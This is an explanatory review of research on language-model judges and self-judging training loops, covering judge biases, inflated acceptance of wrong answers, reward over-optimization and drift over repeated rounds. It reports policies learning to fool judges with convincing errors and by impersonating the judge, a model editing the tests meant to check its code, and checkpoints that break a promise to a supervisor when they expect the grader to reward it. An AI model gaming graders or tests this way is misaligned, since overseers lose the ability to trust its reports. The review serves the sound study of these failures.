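| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

The order bias was at most 0.04 for every judge. Soumik ran the tests between April and June 2025, and newer models may differ.

Markdown could help readers, so two people judged 30 of the style pairs. They preferred markdown 57% of the time, while every model judge except GPT-4o preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. The human figure is only a rough guide because it comes from two people, one of them Soumik. The bias also varied by subject. Claude Sonnet 4 always chose markdown for mathematics and had no preference in creative writing, while GPT-4o preferred prose for creative writing. Some of the preference could be legitimate, since headings and lists may well be more useful in technical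 answers.

The length results are easier to interpret because Soumik also cut complete answers to about 40% of their length. All five judges preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time. They can detect when extra length adds content, but three of them also prefer longer answers when the additions are padding.

A judge can change its verdict when two different answers swap places, even if it favours neither position overall. Tests with identical answers don't detect this, because they reveal only whether a judge leans towards one position. In tests reported in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same verdict in both orders 87.4% of the time, and GPT-oss-120B 80.0%.

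### Can a prompt remove the bias?

Yin and colleagues tested two remedies that need no training. The first warns the judge about a particular bias before it reads the answers. The second, self-debiasing, has the judge check its first verdict for signs of the bias and then decide again. They tested both on seven biases, including length, order, formatting, confident wording and false authority. To test false authority, they added invented citations and scholarly jargon to wrong answers and left the correct ones plain.

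Self-debiasing helped in 20 of 21 combinations of judge and bias. It raised the accuracy of Gemma 4 26B on the length test from 76.4% to 91.6%. False authority was harder to correct:

| Judge | No remedy | Self-debiasing | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 84.4% | 90.6% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 71.2% | 82.4% | 82.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 65.6% | 74.8% |

Claude Opus 4.6 made 106 mistakes on this test. Self-debiasing corrected 28 of them, and the warning corrected 62. When reviewing its verdict, the model typically identified the citation as fabricated and the claim as false, but still classified the verdict as unbiased because the chosen answer was relevant to the question.

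Both remedies name the bias in advance. In a loop, the policy may learn a trick that nobody has listed, so a more general instruction would be more useful. Yin and colleagues tried asking Claude Opus 4.6 to look for any systematic bias. This worked about as well as the specific instruction for order and sentiment. On the length test, it raised accuracy only from 94.0% to 94.8%, while the specific instruction raised it to 98.6%. Self-preference was not among the seven biases they tested, but they did check whether the model judged a verdict more leniently when it was described as the model's own than when it was attributed to another model. The difference was never more than 0.8 points.

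A method that reduces one bias can increase another. In Soumik's experiments, asking judges to reason before giving a verdict reduced Claude Sonnet 4's style bias from 0.68 to 0.49, but moved GPT-4o's length bias from −0.04 to +0.26. None of the tested methods reduced length bias in every judge.

### Random errors and consistent ones

How these biases affect a loop depends on whether they favour the same kind of output on every item. Order effects are close to random. If the loop shuffles the order, a verdict changed by order may help a wrong answer on one problem and a correct answer on the next. Much of the apparent self-preference that disappeared under Roytburg and colleagues' control may also be close to random, if it came from uncertainty on hard questions.

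A model judge may give its own answers a consistent bonus, but the bonus often cancels out. When a policy grades a group of its own answers, every score gets the same bonus. This raises the group mean by that amount and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so the GRPO advantages stay the same. The bonus matters when a loop compares the policy's answers with answers from other sources. It also matters when the judge accepts or rejects each answer separately, because leniency then raises the false-positive rate.

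Familiarity can still bias a model when it compares its own answers, because it finds some of them more probable than others. A judge with this bias favours whatever the policy already tends to write. This resembles the sharpening that Huang and colleagues describe, and it helps only where the probable answers are also good. It could also contribute to the growth of self-bias over repeated rounds of refinement, which Guey and Bougault note in earlier work.

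Style bias is the clearest case of a consistent judging error that affects some of a policy's answers more than others. Length bias is similar, although its direction depends on the judge. Confident wording and invented citations are more dangerous because they can make a wrong answer beat a correct one. All of these biases can push training in the same direction across many unrelated tasks, a property called error coherence. For example, a habit of adding headings can raise the score on almost every problem, while learning to solve one problem may raise the score only on that problem and a few like it.

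## What happens when a model is trained against its own verdicts

Researchers can measure how far a judge's consistent errors can push a policy by using tasks with known answers, hiding those answers from the training loop, and checking the policy's outputs against them.

### How large the gap can get

Write a for the policy's accuracy, f for the judge's false-positive rate and n for its false-negative rate, the share of correct answers it rejects. In these symbols, the judge–truth gap is

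gap = (1 − a)f − a·n

The gap is at most 1 − a, a limit that a judge reaches by accepting every answer.

Zhou measured these rates for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters that graded its own answers to school maths problems. Before training, a was 0.209, f was 0.651 and n was about 0.036, so the gap was

0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 ≈ 0.51

In one run, f rose to 0.906 during training while a and n barely changed, leaving a gap of about 0.72. The gap averaged 0.735 over three runs, close to the limit of 0.80. Most of it existed before training began, because the judge already accepted two thirds of the wrong answers.

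Youden's index fell from 0.31 to 0.06 in the same run. In Rad and colleagues' analysis of GRPO, improvement is guaranteed whenever this index is positive, but only if the error rates stay fixed. That guarantee doesn't cover Zhou's run, which used DPO and had changing error rates.

### More accepted answers, but no more correct ones

The problems came from GSM8K, a set of word problems with whole-number answers that a program can check. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions and scored them from 0 to 1 without an answer key. The loop accepted answers that scored at least 0.5, paired them with rejected answers to the same question, and trained the model on the pairs by DPO. After two rounds, Zhou checked the model's final answers to 1,319 other questions against the answer key.

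Acceptance rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. Zhou found the same pattern in five-round runs checked on 128 questions.

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by switching off the model's reasoning and telling it to return only a final answer and a trace of its working. The same model solves 93% of these problems when it can reason at length. The judge was told to solve each problem independently, but its reply was limited to 256 tokens.

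Because the same model answered the questions and judged the answers, training could have made the judge more lenient without changing the answers much. Zhou tested this by having the original model judge wrong answers from before and after training. On a sample of 128 questions, its false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89% for the 4B model, from 44% to 93% for the 8B model and from 60% to 89% for the 14B model, so the answers had become more convincing. The accepted wrong answers were shorter on average than before training, with a tidy structure and faulty arithmetic.

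In a control run with the same algorithm and data, Zhou rewarded exact matches with the correct answer. Accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap changed by less than 1 point. In the matching run with the judge's reward, acceptance rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat. The inflation therefore came from the judge's verdicts, not from DPO. Even perfect labels added only 3 points of accuracy in so short a run, so the flat accuracy is weaker evidence against self-grading than the rise in acceptance.

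### Errors that persuade other judges

If the policy had only learned to exploit quirks of its own judge, a different model should catch the errors. Zhou had the 4B policy's answers graded by four other models that had taken no part in the training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before | After | Youden's index, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the policy's own judge) | 65.1% | 90.6% | 0.313 | 0.059 |
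| Qwen3 8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 0.360 | 0.102 |
| Qwen3 14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 0.377 | 0.165 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 0.207 | 0.051 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 0.270 | 0.082 |

Zhou's explanation is that a judge without a reference answer scores how plausible an answer looks, and that models from different developers rate similar answers as plausible. If so, adding more judges of the same kind should help little, but requiring a judge to give its own answer first should help a lot. Zhou tested both remedies, and the results matched these predictions.

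The evidence is weaker for Llama than for the other models. Its false-positive rate rose by only 9 points, and about half of the fall in its Youden's index came from accepting fewer correct answers (65% after training, down from 75%).

### Where the effect shrinks or disappears

The gap formula implies that a policy with few wrong answers leaves little room for inflation. Zhou's results fit:

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Limit on the gap | Gap after training |
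|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, maths, reasoning off | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
| Qwen3 8B, maths, reasoning off | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points |
| Qwen3 4B, maths, reasoning on | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
| Qwen3 4B, TruthfulQA | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that invite common misconceptions, the judge accepted fewer answers than were correct. On maths with reasoning on, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training, but the gap between accepted and correct answers was small because there were few wrong answers to accept. A small gap at high accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the judge is good.

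A harder benchmark doesn't necessarily produce a larger gap. On difficult MATH problems, Qwen3 4B with reasoning on was right 64% of the time, and the gap before training was only 8.6 points. The judge's strictness also matters. Inflation was weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, which initially accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers. The gap was not much smaller in larger models. With reasoning off, it was 64 points at 1.7B and 53 points at 14B.

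Zhou proposes f × (1 − a), measured before training, as a warning score. This is the first term of the gap formula, so it nearly equals the initial gap when the judge rejects few correct answers. Calculating it requires at least a sample of labelled answers.

The outcome also depends on chance. Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge, using five random seeds. In three runs, acceptance rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86%, while accuracy stayed at about 24%. In the other two, acceptance ended at 60% and 64%. A developer who ran the loop only once could easily have missed the problem. In the three affected runs, answers also grew longer, and 40% to 44% of them hit the length limit, compared with 14% before training. Gemma's convincing errors thus differed from Qwen's, which had become shorter.

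### Picking the judge's favourite of 16 programs

A judge's errors can inflate the scores it gives even without any training. Zhou had Qwen3 1.7B, with reasoning enabled, write 16 programs for each of 120 recent coding problems. The same model judged the programs, and hidden unit tests determined which ones worked. With one program per problem, the judge's acceptance rate was 20 points above the true pass rate. When the judge selected the program it rated highest of the 16, the gap grew to 58.8 points, while the true pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%.

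Having more candidates gives a wrong program more chances to get through. Suppose all 16 programs for a problem are wrong and the judge accepts each with a probability of 30%, independently of the others. The chance that it accepts at least one is

1 − 0.7¹⁶ ≈ 99.7%

It is less clear why selection improved quality so little. In a separate test on single programs, the judge accepted about 88% of the correct ones and 45% of the wrong ones. The filtering formula predicts that such a judge would raise a 30% pass rate to about 46%. But rates pooled across problems can overstate how much a judge helps, and this judge may mostly have been telling easy problems from hard ones.

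Among other judges, Qwen3 8B inflated the score of the same programs by 37.8 points and Gemma 3 12B by 52.2. Llama 3.1 8B scored them 10.6 points too low under a strict instruction and 72.2 points too high under a lenient one. The wording of a judge's prompt can thus matter more than the choice of judge.

### Reward over-optimization

Researchers knew of this kind of failure before self-judging loops became common. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the gold model's choices, optimized a policy against a proxy, and scored the results with the gold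 model.

As optimization continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues described the gold score in terms of d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from its starting point:

best-of-n selection: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

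Here α represents the benefit of optimizing against the proxy, and β how quickly that benefit erodes. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n selection and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Larger proxies had a lower β, so the policy could move further before its quality fell. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less, but the gap between the proxy and gold scores was almost the same. A penalty on KL divergence worked much like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance.

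Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in true quality to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For instance, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Random noise alone would not explain the decline. If the proxy score equals true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, choosing answers with high scores partly selects for noise, so true quality rises more slowly than the score, but it still rises.

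Zhou trained with DPO, which has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with quality measured by GPT-4's preferences.

Zhou's curve, by contrast, shows no initial improvement and no later decline. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimization as the stage at which raising the proxy reward lowers the true reward. Zhou's maths runs didn't over-optimize by this definition, because the policy did not get worse even though the judge's score lost almost all of its connection to correctness.

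### When accuracy falls as well

Accuracy can also collapse. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used GRPO to train small Qwen2.5 models to write full solutions to GSM8K problems. The judges were separate, frozen models that gave a one-word verdict on whether the final answer was correct, and no penalty kept the policy near its starting point. The table gives results on 200 held-out problems for six of the twelve combinations of judge and policy.

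| Judge | Policy | Accuracy, start → step 150 | Acceptance, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 61% → 43% | 78% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |

Zhou uses the starting accuracy to predict how bad a loop can get, but that prediction fails when training makes the policy worse. With the OLMo judge, the gap reached 98 points, exceeding the 67-point limit implied by the starting accuracy.

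When rewarded for correct answers, the 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points. The 0.5B policy gained 2.2 points, too little to distinguish from chance, so its failure to improve under the best judge is not clearly due to the judge. Its falls to 9% and 2% are more clearly due to the judging, since it stayed at about 32% when rewarded for correct answers.

The accepted errors were mostly ordinary wrong solutions. In one problem, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy worked out each number correctly but gave their sum as 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge accepted the answer.

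Within each model family, the policy fooled the larger judge less. Across families, size did not reliably predict how easily the policy fooled a judge, because results for judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters differed widely. Wang also found that convincing errors do not always transfer between judges. Llama 3.2 3B accepted some of the errors that had fooled the 3B and 7B Qwen judges, but it was hardly any more likely to accept errors that had fooled the 1.5B Qwen judge.

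Even true accuracy can give a false impression of progress if researchers measure it on the training samples. This accuracy rose in 11 of the 12 combinations. In the four that Wang examined more closely, most of the rise came from sharpening, in which the policy's random samples become more like the answer it gives when it always chooses the most likely token. That answer did not become correct more often.

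### Stronger models and reasoning

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested a stronger policy with reasoning switched on. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style maths, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems, and the policy started slightly below that. The policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward continued to rise. When an answer checker replaced the judge as the source of reward, accuracy peaked at 77.3%.

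The judge's reward thus produced more than half the gain available from exact answers before the policy learned to exploit it. This pattern resembles the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues described more than Zhou's flat line. A developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

The policy also used more blatant tricks than faulty arithmetic, such as adopting an authoritative tone, declaring problems flawed and inserting comments written as if by the judge. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its outputs impersonated the judge. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, even though its weights never changed. Kenton and colleagues also tried showing the judge two solutions side by side, but the policy learned to exploit that reward faster. Pairwise comparison may therefore not make a good training reward,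 even though it helped Singh and colleagues select programs.

Zhou switched off reasoning to get many wrong answers on a task that a program can check with certainty. The results show what can happen when most of a policy's answers are wrong and its judge is lenient. They do not show that a stronger model will fail to improve, and Kenton and colleagues' policy did improve at first. But the problem may persist even when a model can reason. A stronger model gets fewer easy problems wrong, but developers want it to improve on the problems it still fails. In Zhou's coding experiment, the policy was wrong about 70% of the time with reasoning on.

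The judge's failure may also be harder to avoid in other settings than in Zhou's, where the judge could have solved almost all of the maths problems if it had worked them out at length. On problems at the edge of a model's ability, neither the policy nor an equally skilled judge can reliably produce a correct solution.

### What carries over to new questions

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) studied short factual questions, where an answer includes no reasoning that could make it persuasive. In 814 runs, they trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer earned 0, and "I don't know" earned 0.5.

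On the training questions, judges accepted their own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the gap was only 3 points. The students had mostly memorised individual wrong answers, whereas Zhou's policies produced convincing errors on questions they had never seen. The form of the answers may explain why the two results differ. When Yue and Vance used a grader that favoured long answers, the students gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. A policy that writes out its working can likewise learn a convincing form and reuse it on any problem.

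Training also passed a judge's doubts about a whole category on to the model. One strict judge rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states. After training on these verdicts, Llama 3.1 8B refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known, including Rome for the Roman Empire. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of those it had refused. Wrong rejections reduce the judge–truth gap, so a check for inflated acceptance alone would miss the damage. Overall accuracy and the rate of "I don't know" did not reveal it either.

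### Models that learn what their grader wants

A policy can learn to exploit a judge without knowing that the judge exists, because training makes accepted answers more probable. But a model may also form beliefs about what its grader rewards and act on them in new situations. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. When the grader rewards what the developers want, reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves like a well-intentioned one.

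The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing a model's beliefs. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader preferred one coding style and the developers the opposite style. A second copy read documents with the preferences reversed. The grader gap is the difference in how often the two copies used a style f:

grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f and the developers don't − rate of f when the developers prefer f and the grader doesn't

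A positive gap means the model favored the grader's preference over the users'. Specifying both preferences matters because a model told only the grader's might assume that users share it.

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. Later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, developers and a fictional EU law. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, their preferences changed comparatively little.

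The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), also covers honesty. Models had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. The next table gives the share that broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believed the grader rewarded task completion | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
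| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In both conditions, the documents said OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed honesty would be rewarded, and much less honest when it believed dishonesty would be.

Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen this tendency. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that learned to edit the tests meant to check its code. Its average grader gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The increase was smaller for a similarly trained version of Kimi K2.5, whose gap rose from 2 points to 15.

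The o3 evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the documents described an automated code grader, not a model grading itself. If reward-seeking also develops in self-judging loops, it will affect some held-out checks more than others. A reward-seeking model still has to produce the right answer to pass an exact-match maths test, but it can pass an honesty test because it predicts that the test rewards honesty, and behave differently when it predicts that something else will be rewarded.

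## How self-feedback shifts style, opinion and self-preference over repeated rounds

Essays and translations have no answer key, so a loop trained on them can drift for many rounds before anyone notices. To measure the drift, researchers have to hire raters or compare the text with a human-written one. The judge–truth gap is then a difference between two scores rather than between two percentages.

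Three causes can produce this drift. The judge may score certain outputs higher, so selecting or revising by its verdicts favours them. The training data may narrow, because a model's own text under-represents what it seldom writes. Small shifts may also accumulate across updates if each round of training starts from the previous round's weights. Most loops combine all three causes, and only experiments that vary one at a time can separate their effects.

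### Ten rounds of self-revision

*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studied a loop that doesn't change the model's weights. A model answered a prompt, criticized its answer and revised it, and the loop kept the revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version. The team tested six models, including GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 2, on three tasks: translating Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English, writing texts that had to include about 30 given concepts, and solving MATH problems.

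They defined self-bias with two statistics. The simpler one is the average scoring error:

bias = average of (model's score − true score)

A bias of zero can still hide a lopsided pattern of errors, so the team also used distance skewness. With x₁, x₂ and so on as the individual errors, and the sums running over all pairs,

distance skewness = 1 − Σ|xᵢ − xⱼ| / Σ|xᵢ + xⱼ|

Distance skewness is 0 when the errors are symmetric around zero and 1 when the judge overrates every answer by the same amount. If a judge overrates one answer by 4 points and underrates four others by 1 point each, its bias is 0 but its distance skewness is 0.375. Neither statistic compares the model's own outputs with anyone else's, so a judge that is lenient towards everything would also appear self-biased.

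Translation scores ran from 0 for a perfect translation down to −25, with 1 point off for a minor error and 5 for a major one. The true scores mostly came from BLEURT, a learned metric that compares a translation with a reference. A graduate student also marked Yoruba translations by three of the models, with these results:

| Model | Bias before revision | Bias after ten rounds | Skewness before revision | Skewness after ten rounds |
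|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19.6 | 21.9 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 | 0.46 | 0.77 |

The translations did not measurably improve. GPT-3.5 Turbo's bias grew least, probably because it had little room to grow. No score can be higher than 0, so the bias cannot exceed the average number of points the translations should lose.

One Yoruba sentence described mice that used to have diabetes but no longer did. GPT-4 first translated it as describing rats without diabetes that then developed it. After two revisions, the translation still had this error, and little had changed except the surrounding wording. The human score was −11 for both versions, while GPT-4's own score rose from −11 to 0.

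The revisions did make the text more fluent, according to a separate automatic metric. In another test, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini paraphrased 100 translations by an unrelated system. The paraphrases were worse than the originals, but all three models overrated them. GPT-4 and Gemini had underrated the originals, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had shown less bias in their favour. This fits Wataoka and colleagues' idea that judges favour familiar text.

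Self-feedback worked better when errors were easy to find. On the concept task, the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's texts that included every concept rose from about 2% to about 20% by the fifth round, then stalled. The model's own estimate of that share rose faster than the actual share throughout.

### How much selection contributes

The loop kept only revisions with higher scores, so the model's score could not fall, and errors that raised it accumulated along with any real preference. The bias could therefore grow even if the model's preference for its own writing did not.

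Xu and colleagues also tested three open models without revision. Each model wrote several translations of a sentence and kept the one it scored highest. As the number of candidates rose from 1 to 32, the bias rose from 8.8 to 20.9 for Llama 2 7B, from 12.4 to 18.5 for Mixtral and from 14.8 to 18.5 for DeepSeekMoE. As in Zhou's selection among 16 programs, no training took place, so the increase must come from the judge's verdicts, not the training data or update rule. The experiment doesn't separate consistent preferences from random errors.

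The bias of Llama 2 70B levelled off after the fifth round of revision, while that of the smaller 7B and 13B versions kept growing.

External feedback helped more. The team gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini error reports from InstructScore, a model that had access to the reference translation. The reports gave the location, type and severity of each error but no correction. All three models' translations improved over five rounds, and GPT-4's sentence about the mice reached a human score of −1. The models could evidently fix mistakes they had failed to find. However, a loop working on new text would not have the reference translation that InstructScore needs.

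### Essays and shared context

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) found a similar divergence without any selection. They started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. A model acting as judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 against a written rubric and suggested changes, and the same model then acted as author and rewrote the essay. For five rounds, each rewrite replaced the previous version regardless of score.

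Human raters with a background in the humanities scored the essays using the same rubric. Three people rated each essay, and nobody saw two versions from the same sequence. With GPT-3.5, the judge and the raters gave the original essays similar scores, but the judge's scores then rose well above the raters' scores, which fell in the last round. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were still inflated, but less so, and the raters' scores rose in the later rounds.

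The team then had GPT-3.5 score the same essays without seeing the earlier exchange. These scores stayed close to the human ones, so the model's ratings diverged from people's only when it scored the essays inside the conversation.

To find out why, Pan and colleagues varied how many previous rounds the author and the judge could see, giving each either one or three. The judge's scores diverged from the human scores when both roles saw the same history, and the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. When one role saw more than the other, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Whether the two roles shared the context therefore mattered more than how much of it they saw. Pan and colleagues hypothesize that a shared history leads the author and the judge to misread the rubric in the same way, so the judge doesn't catch the author's mistakes.

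Each condition had only 23 essays, so a gap that was no longer statistically significant may have shrunk without disappearing. A fresh context may also not be enough. The models Xu and colleagues tested saw only the latest version or the latest feedback at each step, and their scores still became inflated, although selection contributed to the inflation.

### Self-revision in newer models

Both experiments used models now far behind the best. Newer models also failed to improve in tests from 2025, but those tests provide less evidence about inflated scores. In *FinLFQA* (2025), a test of long answers to financial questions, revision based only on self-feedback made every tested model's answers worse. Feedback from Llama 3.3 70B helped Llama 3.2 3B but not the 1B version, which suggests that a model needs some minimum skill to use good criticism.

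*RefineBench* (2025), which scores answers against checklists, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro did better when it reasoned for longer but still gained little from extra rounds of self-revision. Most models stopped on their own after three or four rounds, often with poor answers, since even the best model had a pass rate below 32% after five. These results don't show whether the models' scores would have risen from round to round, as GPT-4's did.

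### Political drift without a judge

Opinions can also drift in a loop that has no judge. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on 1,518 US political news articles, with equal numbers from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The trained model wrote 1,518 new articles by continuing passages from the originals, the next model trained on those, and so on for ten generations. A separate classifier measured the articles' political leaning, but nothing scored or filtered them for training.

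Before this training, the classifier labelled 46.8% of GPT-2's articles as right-leaning. Training on the balanced human-written articles raised the share to 53.7%. It rose to 67.6% by the sixth generation of synthetic training, then levelled off.

Wang, Wu and colleagues argue that the political drift is a separate process from model collapse, a known risk of repeated training on synthetic text. In model collapse, each generation loses some of what was rare in the one before, and the text eventually degrades. One remedy controlled both problems when the first model had trained on balanced articles, but it failed to stop the political drift when the first model had trained only on centrist ones. The neurons whose weights changed along with the bias were also largely different from those whose weights changed along with text quality, though this is only a correlation. In the first version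 of the paper, the researchers reported that two remedies worked against both problems. In the published version (2025), they conclude that the bias can keep growing after collapse is under control.

The experiment rules out a judge's preference as the cause of the drift, but it doesn't show that narrowing data is the only cause. The first increase followed training on balanced human text, so part of the drift must come from leanings GPT-2 already had. GPT-2 also wrote its articles without random sampling, so a slight lean in its probabilities could become a strong lean in its text, much as sharpening turns a model's most probable answer into its only one.

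### Preference bias rises while disparate bias falls

Comparing synthetic text with human-written data gives a better estimate of what the synthetic text contributes. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, presented at ACL, a leading language technology conference. In their loop, a model trains on its own answers to users' prompts, and the users it serves poorly gradually leave, so later training data contains fewer of their prompts. The team simulated these departures with a fixed schedule instead of real users.

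They measured two kinds of bias. Preference bias is a lean towards the favoured group's content. They measured it on news articles, where the favoured group was right-leaning, and on a test of whether models prefer factual to creative writing. Disparate bias is the gap in performance between the groups, which they measured as the difference in accuracy between easy school maths and olympiad problems.

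In the news task, the left-leaning share of the prompts fell from 40% to 22% over three rounds. The team trained some models on human-written continuations of these articles and others on synthetic ones. They also varied the update rule, either restarting from the base model each round or continuing from the previous model. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B wrote a right-leaning continuation on a balanced set of articles after three rounds. At the start, it did so 55.9% of the time.

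| Training text | Restarted each round | Continued from the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 60.9% | 59.8% |
| Model-written | 64.9% | 71.4% |

The changing mix of articles alone accounts for a rise of 4 or 5 points, which appears even with human text. Model-written text added another 4 points when training restarted each round and almost 12 when it continued. With 1,000 test articles, the 4-point difference could be due to chance, but the 12-point difference is too large. The update rule made little difference with human text, so the combination of synthetic text and continued training seems to cause most of the harm. Keeping the data from all earlier rounds, including the original human text, slowed the rise in preference bias but didn't reverse it.

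Disparate bias fell over the same kind of loop, but so did overall accuracy. If a model's accuracy drops from 80% to 60% on easy problems and from 40% to 30% on hard ones, the gap narrows from 40 points to 30 even though both results are worse. A shrinking gap between groups is therefore a poor sign of fairness unless someone also checks the level of performance.

The team's remedy generates several answers to each prompt and keeps those with the highest reward:

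reward = fluency + 3 × match

In the news task, match is +1 if the text is similar enough to the human-written continuation and −1 if it isn't. The method also draws more samples for the disadvantaged group. It reduced preference bias more than any of the four alternatives on the news task, and on the writing test only keeping all the earlier data did better. Like the error reports in Xu and colleagues' experiment, the method depends on a human reference text, so it corrects the loop with information from outside it.

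### When small shifts add up

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested the update rule more directly. They gave models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, superstitious optimism or a mystical tone, and then trained successive models on their predecessors' output. GPT-4o-mini rated the strength of each trait from 1 to 100 but did not choose the training data. A trait counted as amplified if it rose at least 15 points above its initial level in the fourth round or later.

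When each new model started from the original weights and imitated its predecessor's text, the traits mostly persisted or faded. In the experiments with free-form documents, only 12 of 270 runs amplified a trait. The exceptions in chat training were fragile. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model had trained on 24 examples but almost disappeared when it had trained on 26, and none of ten repeats with new random seeds reproduced the growth.

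This seems to contradict the GPT-2 result. A theoretical paper, *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, may explain why. It treats each model as a learner with prior leanings, and Roe and colleagues say it proves that such leanings grow as models train on one another's output. GPT-2 leaned right from the start, whereas Roe and colleagues implanted traits in models that did not have them. Each restart from the original weights would then pull the model back towards its old behaviour.

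DPO gave a different result. In each round, the chosen answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model. When training continued from the latest weights, the traits grew across a wide range of settings, in some runs until they reached an extreme. When each round restarted from the original weights, this growth mostly disappeared. Both versions labelled the pairs by the same rule, so the difference comes from the weights each round started from.

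The mathematics of DPO shows why continuing matters. In the continued version, the penalty applied to distance from the previous round's model instead of the original one, so the policy could move further away each round. Write r(y) for how strongly the labels favour an answer y, and β for the strength of the penalty. If r stays the same and each round reaches its ideal solution, the probability of y after N rounds is proportional to

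original probability × exp(N · r(y) / β)

If each round of training restarts from the original model, the shifts from separate rounds don't accumulate. Suppose a model writes in an effusive style 20% of the time, and each round of training doubles the odds of that style. A model that restarts each round never goes above 33%, but one that trains for five rounds without restarting reaches 89%.

Restarting helps only if the data doesn't itself carry the bias forward. In the news experiment, the right-leaning share rose even in the restarted models. Continued DPO isn't always harmful. When Wang, Cai and colleagues chose the better answer in each pair purely by coherence, the right-leaning share fell from 63.1% to 61.3% over three rounds of continued training, and coherence improved. Repeated updates compound whatever the labels consistently reward, which in that case was coherence.

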